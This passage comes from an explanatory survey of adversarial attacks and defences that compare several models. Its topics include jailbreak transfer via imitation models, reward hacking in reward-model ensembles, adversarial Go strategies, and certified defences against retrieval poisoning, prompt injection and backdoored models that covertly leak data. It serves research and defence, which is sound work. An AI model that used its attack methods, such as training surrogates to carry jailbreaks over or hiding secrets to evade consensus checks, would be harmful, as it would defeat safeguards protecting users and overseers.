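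Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate the same job applicants, then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers' choices had been unrelated. A rejection isn't necessarily an error, so the 20% is not a failure rate, but it shows how quickly adding models can stop helping.

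#### Jailbreaks and shared representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied jailbreaks rather than wrong answers to test questions. They compared the internal activity of open models on harmless prompts to see whether two models represent the same prompts as similar. Pairs that were alike in this respect also tended to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Low similarity was less reliable as a predictor, since some pairs with quite different representations still shared many failures.

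They then made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless requests. After this training, jailbreaks built against the imitator worked better on the original. An attacker can therefore build a useful stand-in for a secret model from its ordinary answers. Training a small model to imitate a large one is also a popular and cheap way for defenders to get a second model, but that model is likely to inherit the weaknesses it is supposed to reveal.

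### Ensembles of reward models

Models can also fail together when nobody intends an attack. Developers often train a language model to write answers that get high scores from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training moves the language model towards that kind, just as a gradient attack moves a picture towards a wrong label. Researchers call this reward hacking.

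An ensemble of reward models should help against answers that exploit one of them, since the others should score those answers poorly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested which kind of difference between the members matters. Such models are first pretrained on a very large body of general text, then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of human preferences. The researchers pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size, all nearly equal in accuracy on ordinary data. For judging summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

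The models were therefore nearly equivalent on ordinary tests, but they often disagreed when choosing the best of many outputs. In one experiment, a language model wrote 64 summaries of a text and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Among the largest reward models, pairs that shared their pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, and pairs with different pretraining did so 26% of the time. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time.

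The scores show the same effect. A single random summary scored 0.67 on average. The reward model used to pick the best of 64 summaries scored its pick at 2.88, a gain of 2.21. Scores from models with the same pretraining showed 89% of that gain, while scores from models with different pretraining showed only 76%. Much of the gain was presumably real, so even perfect judges would find part of it, but the extra 13 percentage points appeared only when the models shared pretraining.

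Averaging the scores of five reward models improved the choice of summaries. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning did, and 90.0% when the members differed in pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same human preferences as the others, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model that was not trained on those preferences also favoured the ensembles, though it detected more reward hacking.

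The difference grew when the language model trained against the scores, which is a stronger form of search than picking from 64 candidates. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. When Eisenstein and colleagues cut that penalty to a third with medium-sized reward models, the larger model's score for the summaries fell from 1.66 to 1.56 under the fine-tuning ensemble but still rose from 1.85 to 2.04 under the pretraining ensemble.

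#### Errors that every member shared

Even separately pretrained reward models agreed on some bad answers. An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of mistakes. On the factual accuracy task, varying the pretraining gave hardly any advantage over varying the fine-tuning, probably because every reward model favoured short summaries with few details.

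The summaries show how this can happen. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so each reward model could learn that length is good. The human data contained few very long summaries to correct this, and all the models in the ensemble kept rewarding length in that range. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to be high near the decision boundary but too low far from the training data. Image attacks that continued past the boundary exploited the same weakness in dropout-based detectors.

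Later work has mostly made such ensembles more efficient. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a related design, some researchers attach several small output layers to one shared network, and others fine-tune several small sets of additional weights. The second method worked better in one comparison. Both save computing power by sharing the pretrained network, but in the experiments above, that sharing limited an ensemble's value.

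### Go programs that lose to the same strategy

Several teams have independently built programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against one of them, KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network during training, but in games it could only place stones or pass. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to human amateurs.

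Without further training, the attacking program won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These low rates suggest that the weakness is mainly KataGo's, though the attacker was also at a disadvantage because it chose its moves by simulating KataGo's replies, and the other programs often replied differently.

People had more success transferring the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the games and learned to build the rings without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server and also beat Leela Zero. Others have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The programs shared the weakness, and the low transfer rate measured only how well one particular set of moves carried over. Transfer tests on images or prompts could mislead a defender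 in the same way if a slightly more general attack would work on both models.

KataGo can play the move its network proposes, or it can search first, using the network to examine many possible continuations. The attacker won every game against KataGo without search. More search helped, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. The search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it repeats the network's misjudgement.

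Versions of KataGo from different points in its training differed more in how often the same attack beat them. An earlier attack, which tricked the program into ending the game too soon, won nearly every game against the latest version without search, but only about 22% against a version from about a quarter of the way through training. The ring attack, however, worked well against that older version and failed only against a much earlier one.

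KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version that used a little search. After further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version, even though KataGo searched far more. It still won with rings, built in a slightly different way.

### Which differences between neighbours helped

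Varying the pretraining has the clearest evidence of reducing shared failures, because Eisenstein and colleagues changed the pretraining seed and held everything else constant. Changing only the fine-tuning seed helped much less. In some of the image experiments described earlier, the ten classifiers that Hsu and colleagues took as members of a Rashomon set all shared one pretrained network, so they may fail together more often than separately pretrained classifiers would. A developer who wants the larger reduction has to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage of training.

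Models from different companies or with different architectures agreed on wrong answers a few percentage points less often, on average. This evidence comes from existing models, which differ in many ways at once, and the Google and Writer models show that knowing who made two models doesn't reliably predict how much their errors overlap. Measuring the overlap directly is more reliable and takes little effort.

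Choosing a less accurate neighbour would also reduce shared errors, and keeping an old version of the model would in some cases do the same. But a weaker model disagrees more often on ordinary inputs, which causes more false alarms.

Giving the same network more time to search left most of the weakness in place, and training one model to imitate another made shared failures more likely. Models with different seeds, architectures or developers still shared the failures that came from what they had in common, such as human preferences that slightly favour long answers, or practice games in which rings of stones hardly ever mattered. The Go amateurs who beat the attacking program had learned the game in a completely different way.

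## Proofs that comparison works under stated limits

Tests can't rule out a better attack, but researchers have proved guarantees for a few comparison defences. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the answer on a given input, even if the attack is adaptive or uses a method not yet invented. Each proof depends on a condition, such as a maximum attack size or a minimum number of safe models, and guarantees nothing if that condition fails.

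### Voting over noisy versions of a picture

In randomised smoothing, the developer adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common label as the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large an attack this vote can withstand.

Write f for the network and ε for the noise, which comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, separately for each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1). The answer g(x) is the label c with the largest value of

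P(f(x + ε) = c).

Each noise pattern ε also defines its own network, f_ε(x) = f(x + ε), which is f with all its decision boundaries shifted by the same amount. A vote over noisy pictures is therefore also a vote over shifted copies of the model. These copies count as neighbouring models only if f classifies noisy pictures well.

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No change to the picture of length less than

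R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With noise of 0.25, a top label at 90% and a runner-up at 10%, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. The noisy versions of a picture form a cloud around it, and an attack δ moves the centre of the cloud. The old and new clouds overlap, so f can't treat them entirely differently. If f labels 90% of the old cloud "bus", the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. It still labels a share

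Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the new cloud "bus". An attack of length 0.16 leaves at least 74%, and only at 0.32 can the share drop to 50%. Since no network can do worse, the result holds for any architecture. It is also the best possible result from these probabilities alone, because for every longer attack some network fits the same probabilities and changes its vote.

An operator sees only the picture that arrives, which an attacker may already have changed. If that picture has a radius of 0.32, every picture within 0.32 of it gets the same label from the vote, including the original if the attacker's change was smaller than that. Stability is therefore a trustworthy sign when the attacker's change is smaller than the radius. Attackers defeated several detectors described earlier by moving a picture to a place where noisy or altered copies agreed on the wrong label. To do this to a smoothed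 classifier, they must move the picture by at least the radius. The usual limit of 8 out of 255 allows changes to a CIFAR-10 photograph of length up to 1.74, well above 0.32.

Shifting the copies doesn't always make the model more robust. As the formula for linear neighbours showed, an attack is as effective against a model with a parallel boundary as against the original. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear model gives back the same model, with a certificate equal to the true distance to the boundary. Any gain in robustness must come from the noise averaging out the bends in a deep network's boundary.

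The developer also can't compute p_A exactly and must estimate it from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy versions all get the same label and she accepts a 0.1% chance of error, she can conclude only that p_A is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62 for noise of 0.25. If all 100,000 versions in a larger sample get the same label, the radius is 0.95, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by little more than half.

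More noise increases the radius but makes pictures harder to classify. The next table shows results on ImageNet, a set of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that the vote labels correctly with at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
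| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These results are from 2019, so they illustrate the trade-off, not what a current system could reach. The radii are also small. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph 224 pixels across, alters each colour value by about a third of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

### Two rounds of masks against a sticker

An attacker who puts a printed sticker on an object changes a few pixels by a large amount. In a square of 32 by 32 pixels, the change can have a length of up to 55, far beyond any radius in the table. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) addresses this attack by comparing a network's answers when masks hide different parts of the picture. The attacker knows the whole defence and may choose the patch's content and position, but the patch must not exceed a size the developer sets in advance.

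The masks must cover every possible position of the patch, so that at least one of them hides it completely. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the developer moves the mask by

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉

pixels at a time (rounding up) and makes it p + s − 1 pixels wide. A patch that sticks out of one mask then lies completely under the next. For a picture of 224 pixels, a patch of 32 and six positions, the steps are 33 pixels and the masks 64 pixels wide. This gives 36 square masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

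The defence then works in two rounds:

1. The network classifies the picture once under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, the defence returns that label.
2. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask that produced a minority label, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the doubly masked pictures get the same label, the defence returns it. Otherwise, it discards that minority answer and tries the next.
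3. If no minority answer passes, the defence returns the majority label.

Suppose a photograph of a school bus contains a sticker that makes the network output "crocodile". Under 34 of PatchCleanser's 36 masks, enough of the sticker remains visible for the attack to work. One mask hides the whole sticker, and the network outputs "bus". Another hides the wheels but not the sticker, and the network outputs "truck". PatchCleanser then applies a second round of masks to these two pictures. The "bus" picture no longer contains the sticker, so a second mask only hides a bit more of the bus, and the output is always "bus". The "truck" picture fails because the output changes to "bus" when a second mask covers the sticker. PatchCleanser therefore returns "bus", although a majority vote over the first round would have returned "crocodile".

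To certify a picture, the developer takes the clean version with its correct label and runs the network on it under every pair of masks, which makes 666 combinations, counting each mask paired with itself. If the network is right every time, no allowed patch can make PatchCleanser wrong on that picture. This works because a mask that covers the patch makes the attacked picture identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the developer already knows what the network will output.

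The proof covers the three ways the defence can return a label. The first-round answers can't all agree on a wrong label, because the mask that hides the patch produces the right one. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the majority answer were wrong, the right label would be among the minority answers and would already have passed the second round.

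With a vision transformer, a common type of image network, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Its certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the picture was 62.1%, while the best earlier defence reached 26.0%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to 20.5% when the patch covered 25% of the picture. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. On a sample of 500 photographs, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% against one 2% patch and 45.8% against two 1% patches.

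Checking each photograph with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%. An attacker can also slow the defence down with a patch that causes many different answers in the first round, which can force up to about 1,300 model runs instead of 36.

An earlier masking defence called Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% in the same comparison, but it guarantees only an alarm, so anyone can make it refuse to answer by adding a sticker. At settings where both defences were right on about 84% of ordinary photographs, PatchCleanser was certified to recover the right answer on about 60%, and Minority Reports was certified to raise an alarm about as often.

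Unlike smoothing, PatchCleanser can't certify a picture it receives in use, because the check needs a clean copy of the picture and its correct label. The operator knows only that the defence would withstand any allowed patch on about 62% of similar photographs. If the patch is larger than the developer assumed, there may be no mask that covers all of it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Answering from each document separately

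Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal also worked on RobustRAG, a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker may plant a web page claiming that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain, or one containing a prompt injection. If the model reads all the documents together, a single page can change its answer. RobustRAG therefore has the model answer from each document separately, or from small separate groups, and then combines the answers (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*).

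The system retrieves k passages, and the attacker may insert up to k′ passages with any content at any rank, each pushing out an honest one. If the model answers from each passage separately, the attacker controls at most k′ of the k answers.

Combining the answers is harder than counting labels, because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. In one version, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and keeps those whose count reaches a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from the question and these keywords, without seeing the passages again.

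Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and requires a keyword to appear in three answers. Without an attack, "Everest" appears in seven, "Nepal" in three and "Sagarmatha", the mountain's Nepali name, in one. An attacker who replaces one passage can change each count by at most one, so "Everest" stays above the threshold, and "Fuji" and "Sagarmatha" stay below it. The attacker can decide only whether "Nepal" is on the list. The developer runs the final step with and without "Nepal", and if the model answers correctly both times, no single malicious passage can make it answer incorrectly. The guarantee requires a model that always gives the same answer to the same text, so Xiang and colleagues have it choose the most probable next token at each step.

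A second version of RobustRAG works token by token, combining the next-token probabilities that the model computes separately from each passage. A probability can't exceed 1, so a malicious passage has limited influence however confident it makes the model. Suppose the probabilities over ten passages add up to 6.5 for "Everest" and 0.4 for "Fuji". Replacing one passage can lower the first total by at most 1 and raise the second by at most 1, so "Everest" still leads by more than 4.

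On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. Its certified accuracy was 38%. The main tests allowed one malicious passage among ten. Against actual attacks, RobustRAG did much better than its guarantee, reducing their success rate from over 90% to about 10%. These tests used GPT-3.5 and two models with seven billion parameters, all much weaker than current systems.

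Such a defence can work only if the useful honest passages outnumber the malicious ones. If only one page answers an obscure question, a single forged page is enough to stop the defence from settling on an answer. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two documents, such as where a company's founder was born. Reading passages in larger groups would give the model more context for each answer, but one bad passage would spoil a larger share of the answers.

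The limit on malicious passages is plausible for a search engine, where it is hard to get many pages into the top ten results. It is much less plausible for the email assistant in the earlier examples, because anyone can send it ten emails.

### Combining generative models when some are unsafe

Two good language models seldom write the same answer word for word, so a developer who combines them can't just wait for identical outputs. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead compare the probabilities that different models give to the same output. Their method is meant for harmful outputs that nobody can recognise by inspection. A model might hide a credit card number in the fine details of a picture of a horse, making the picture provably indistinguishable from an ordinary one. That model would give that exact picture a far higher probability than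 a model that doesn't hide data would.

The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. She also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks one of the k models at random, and that model produces an output y.
2. The algorithm computes the probability that each of the k models would produce y.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.

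If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and an ordinary sentence has probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 under the three. The average of the two smallest is 0.025 and the average of all three is 0.03, so the algorithm accepts the sentence with probability 0.025/0.03, or about 83% of the time. An output containing a hidden message might have a probability of one in a million under each safe model and 0.3 under the unsafe one. The algorithm accepts that output about once in 100,000 times.

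Let U be any set of harmful outputs, and call a model's chance of producing one its risk. The algorithm's risk is then at most

R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The chance of proposing and accepting y in one round is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to y. This can't exceed the average over the safe models, whatever the other models do. R rounds multiply the chance by at most R. If two safe models each produce harmful outputs one time in a million, 20 rounds give a risk of at most 20 in a million, even if the third model always produces them. The developer doesn't have to define U, the set of harmful outputs, because the bound holds for every set of outputs.

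The bound also doesn't require the models to fail independently, because any flaw that the safe models share is already part of their average risk. But the bound is useless when that risk is high. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time on each of the two safest models, the bound after four rounds is 120%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider their method better suited to backdoors than to jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks already work across models from different companies, whereas an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models.

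The price is that the algorithm may abstain. How often depends on the overlap of the safe models, which is

Δ = Σ_y min pᵢ(y),

where the minimum is over the safe models and the sum over all possible outputs. If one model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. When more than half of the models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

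(1 − Δ/s)^R.

With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, this is 0.9^R. The developer needs 44 rounds to get it below 1%, but that also multiplies the risk bound by 44.

Two safe models can overlap much less on long texts than on short ones. Suppose they differ only in how they choose between two equally good words, with one model picking the first word 70% of the time and the other picking it 30% of the time. Their overlap is 60% for one such choice but below 0.02% for a text with 100 of them, and the formula would then require more than 50,000 rounds to keep abstentions below 1%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can shrink exponentially with length, and suggest that developers design models to overlap more. The method already suits short answers with a fixed form, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

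Their experiment with pictures avoided this difficulty by using one image model as both honest sources, which made the overlap perfect. A third source hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did so in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of them with one round and in none with four. The algorithm worked as the mathematics predicts, but the experiment did not show how often it would abstain with separately developed models.

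A dishonest model can also leak a secret gradually by influencing which honest output the algorithm returns. With R rounds, one response can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits on average, or 2.3 bits for four rounds. The card numbers in the experiment took 67 bits, so the bound allows a complete leak after 29 responses. The algorithm also requires the exact probability of each output under every model, which commercial providers generally don't reveal.

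### Reconstructing an answer from other inputs

Randomised smoothing checks only inputs close to the one it receives. This doesn't help if the attacker trained the model, because the attacker can plant wrong answers for all the inputs near a chosen one with hardly any effect on average accuracy. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to detect fraudulent returns. The seller has built the model so that a small secret change, such as a particular way of writing the address, gets any return approved.

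One defence against backdoors calculates what the right output for a suspicious input should be from the model's outputs on random other inputs, without ever running the model on the suspicious input itself. The developer doesn't have to find the backdoor first, which matters because some backdoors are undetectable.

The simplest case is one where the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input's features. For an input x*, the procedure is:

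1. Draw two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*.
2. Ask the model for its answers at those two inputs.
3. Draw a straight line through the two answers and read off its value at x*.
4. Repeat with new random inputs and take the median of the results.

Suppose the two random inputs lie at distances 4 and 5 from x*, and the model's outputs there are 22 and 25. The output rises by 3 per unit of distance, so the value at x* should be 22 − 4 × 3 = 10. A backdoor might make the model output 500 at x*, but the procedure never queries it there.

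The points are hard to draw because each one, taken by itself, has to look like a random ordinary input. The attacker can't have corrupted many such inputs, or the model would have failed an ordinary accuracy test. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to draw such points on a line when ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region (one without dents or holes).

Taking the median of the repetitions limits the effect of the few corrupted points. Suppose each repetition has a 20% chance of failing, because one of its points is corrupted or the two are too close together. With 21 repetitions, the chance that more than half fail is below 0.9%. These failures are independent, unlike those of separately trained networks, because the defender draws new random points each time.

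The theorem guarantees that, for every x* and every model that is accurate on most inputs, the result is almost certainly close to a value that doesn't depend on the backdoor. The defence needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, n. Learning a linear model from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples.

However, small errors grow. In the example, an error of 0.1 in each of the two answers can cause an error of 0.9 at x*. This gets worse with more features, because random points in many dimensions tend to lie far from x* and at similar distances from it. The error grows in proportion to n. With 100 features, the theorem guarantees an answer within 1 only if the model is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs. If the attacker doesn't control the noise in the true labels and the defender has some clean labelled examples, an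 improved version slows this growth slightly and prevents the attacker from biasing the average answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for two other kinds of function:

- **Polynomials of low degree.** A polynomial of degree d has no power or product of more than d features. The defence uses d + 1 points on the line, and the error grows roughly as (nd²)^d. With 100 features and degree 2, that is a factor of about 160,000.
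- **"Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no features.** These are sums of a few patterns, each with a substantial weight, where a pattern depends on whether an even or odd number of certain features are "yes". They include functions that depend on only a few features and shallow decision trees.

For the second kind, the defence builds a complete clean model. Any model close to the truth must give some weight to every important pattern, even if it has a backdoor. The defender uses a known algorithm to find those patterns by querying the suspect model, then estimates their weights from clean labelled examples. The attacker cannot influence the result, except with negligible probability.

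All these conditions concern the correct answers, not the suspect model. The tax office can test the model's accuracy on a random sample of returns, but in general it has to assume that the truth is close to linear or takes one of the other forms. Nobody has shown that the truth takes any of these forms for a question such as whether a photograph contains a bus, and photographs aren't spread evenly over a convex region of possible pixel values. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

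### What MELON's proof rests on

Zhu and colleagues call MELON "provable" in its full title. The claim concerns the extended version that averages the scores from n neutral tasks. Besides the bound on missed attacks given earlier, they give one for false alarms. If θ is again the alarm threshold and μ_B the expected score for a harmless action, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²).

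With μ_B at 0.3 in the earlier example, this equals the bound on missed attacks, e⁻⁸ or about 0.034%, although the paper gives 0.018%.

The bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about how quickly the average of independent random numbers approaches its expected value. A developer could make the scores for any one email independent by drawing the neutral tasks at random from a large pool. But each email would have its own expected score, and the proof only works if that score is above the threshold for every attack and below it for every harmless action. Zhu and colleagues assume this condition holds, whereas a proof of security would have to establish it.

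Their own results include exceptions among both missed attacks and false alarms. Attacks that work only through the wording of an answer leave no tool calls to match, so adding more neutral tasks would not catch them. In false alarms such as the one for paying a bill, the masked run is likely to repeat the action under most neutral tasks, so more runs would make the false alarm more certain.

Like MELON, randomised smoothing averages over random runs and needs a statistical inequality to estimate the average. Its proof also limits how far an attack of a given size can move that average. MELON's proof has no attack budget and no such limit.

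### What each proof takes as given

| Defence | Limit on the attacker | What else has to hold | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The change is shorter than the radius | The network gives most noisy versions the same label | The vote stays the same |
| PatchCleanser | One patch of a known maximum size | The network is right under every pair of masks | The answer is right |
| RobustRAG | At most k′ of the retrieved passages | Enough honest passages support a good answer | The answer reaches a minimum quality |
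| Consensus sampling | At most k − s of the models | The safe models have low risk and, to avoid abstaining, enough overlap | The risk is at most R times that of the safest models |
| Oblivious defence | The model is accurate on most inputs | The truth has a simple form and the distribution of inputs is known | The answer hardly depends on the backdoor |
| MELON with many tasks | None stated | Every attack scores above the threshold on average, and every harmless action below it | Errors become rare as runs increase |

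An operator can check some of these conditions. Smoothing measures how well the noisy versions of each incoming image agree, and an operator with labelled samples can test a model's average accuracy. But the operator can't tell from an image how much an attacker has changed it, or from the number of retrieved passages how many are malicious. It is equally hard to verify how many models are safe when the danger is a backdoor that no test would find. The operator has to base these limits on knowledge of the attacker's situation, such as how hard it is to get pages into the top search results or to tamper with several companies' models.

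The guarantees also don't carry over from one kind of attack to another. A sticker changes the image by more than the radius within which a smoothed classifier's guarantee holds, and faint noise spread over the whole image is still present outside each of PatchCleanser's masks.

Except for MELON's, these proofs don't assume that different models make independent errors, an assumption that the measurements of shared errors would contradict. Smoothing and the oblivious defence get their independence from random numbers that the defender draws. PatchCleanser and RobustRAG don't need independence, because they limit how many of the answers the attacker can influence. Consensus sampling allows the safe models to share errors and includes those errors in its bound.

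## Proofs of what comparison cannot do

If three classifiers label both an ordinary photograph of a crocodile and an attacked photograph of a school bus "crocodile", a rule that uses only their labels must treat the two photographs alike. It either accepts the bus or rejects every crocodile that all three models recognise. The same is true of any agreement rule and any number of neighbouring models.

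Whether an attacker can produce such a photograph depends on how the models' failures overlap. A classifier's failure set is the set of allowed changes that make it answer "crocodile".

| Failure sets of the three classifiers | Most classifiers that one change can fool | Majority vote | Alarm at any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 1 | Right | Raises an alarm |
| Each pair overlaps, but all three don't | 2 | Can be wrong | Raises an alarm |
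| All three overlap | 3 | Can be wrong | Can stay silent |

Even a tiny common region is enough for an attacker who can find it.

A developer can shrink the common region by comparing the models' scores as well as their labels. The attacker then has to match the scores too, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they made an attacked picture produce the scores of a real crocodile picture.

The argument doesn't show that a joint failure exists for a particular photograph, or that an attacker with limited computing power can find it. Gradient-based searches have found many joint failures for neural networks, but the only known search for the decision trees of Hsu and colleagues took exponential time.

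### A good detector would give a good classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, a detector that withstands attacks of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks half that size. Many developers chose detection because it seemed much easier than classifying attacked inputs correctly.

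He calls a detector robust at distance ε on a photograph if it accepts the unaltered photograph with the right label and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. From such a detector he builds a classifier that always gives a label, and the label is right whenever the attacker changes the photograph by at most ε/2.

Take ε as a change of 8 out of 255 per colour value, and suppose the attacker has changed a photograph of a bus by at most 4. The classifier works as follows:

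1. It runs the detector on the photograph it receives. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it.
2. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches all pictures within 4 of the received one for a picture that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, it guesses.

The search always finds a picture, because the original photograph is within 4 of the received one and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector can accept it only with the label "bus". For the same reason, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

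The search is infeasible in practice because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can be any of the nine whole numbers within 4 of the received value, there are about 10^2931 images to check.

The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at distance 4, a detector can raise an alarm whenever some picture within 4 of the received one has a different label. If an attacker moved a picture of a bus by 8 and the detector accepted it as a crocodile, every picture within 4 of the attacked one would have the label "crocodile", including the picture halfway back to the original. But that picture is also within 4 of the original, where the classifier labels everything "bus", so the detector must raise an alarm.

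A certificate can replace the search in this direction. Smoothing certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. If the operator rejects every picture whose certified radius is below 0.5, then any attack of length below 1 on those 49% produces either the right label or an alarm. But the detector also rejects ordinary photographs whose radius is below 0.5.

#### Checking what detectors claim

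Readers can use this result to judge a detector before anyone has attacked it, by comparing the accuracy claimed for it at distance ε with that of the best known classifier at ε/2. If the claimed accuracy is much higher, either the detector's developers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or the claim is wrong.

Tramèr estimates the claimed accuracy by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and mistakes on ordinary pictures from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, leaving an accuracy of at least 56% against changes of length 4. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% accuracy against changes of length 2. The next table shows four other cases. The classifier results date from 2021 or earlier.

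| Detector | Pictures | Attack size ε | Accuracy claimed by the detector at ε | Accuracy of the best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Length 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Length 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | Length 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 out of 255 per colour value | At least 66% | 79% |

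Of 14 published detectors, 12 had claimed results that the best classifiers could not match. Most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they applied to every attack. One had also tested an adaptive attack on MNIST, with a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. With that budget, a competent attacker could make any detector do no better than guessing.

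The detector by Roth and colleagues passed this check, yet it caught none of the pictures produced by the adaptive attack described earlier. The check can expose implausible claims, but passing it does not show that a claim is true.

The factor of two fits well for defences whose claims are proven. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes below 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% for changes below 8/255.

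The theorem applies to detectors that withstand every input within the budget, including inputs that no real attacker could find. If a detector fails on a few of those, the exhaustive search in step 2 might come across one and return its wrong label. Such a detector would be useful in practice without yielding a robust classifier. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a detector that is secure only against attackers with limited computing power. It also doesn't apply to stickers, because the proof adds two distances, and two small stickers in different places don't make one sticker of twice the size.

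### Random neighbours and repeated attempts

Suppose a defence draws new neighbours at random for every input, and an attacked picture gets past 2% of the possible draws. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts with the same picture is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If the developer had instead drawn the neighbours once and reused them, the picture would have a 2% chance of working, and resubmitting it would give the same result.

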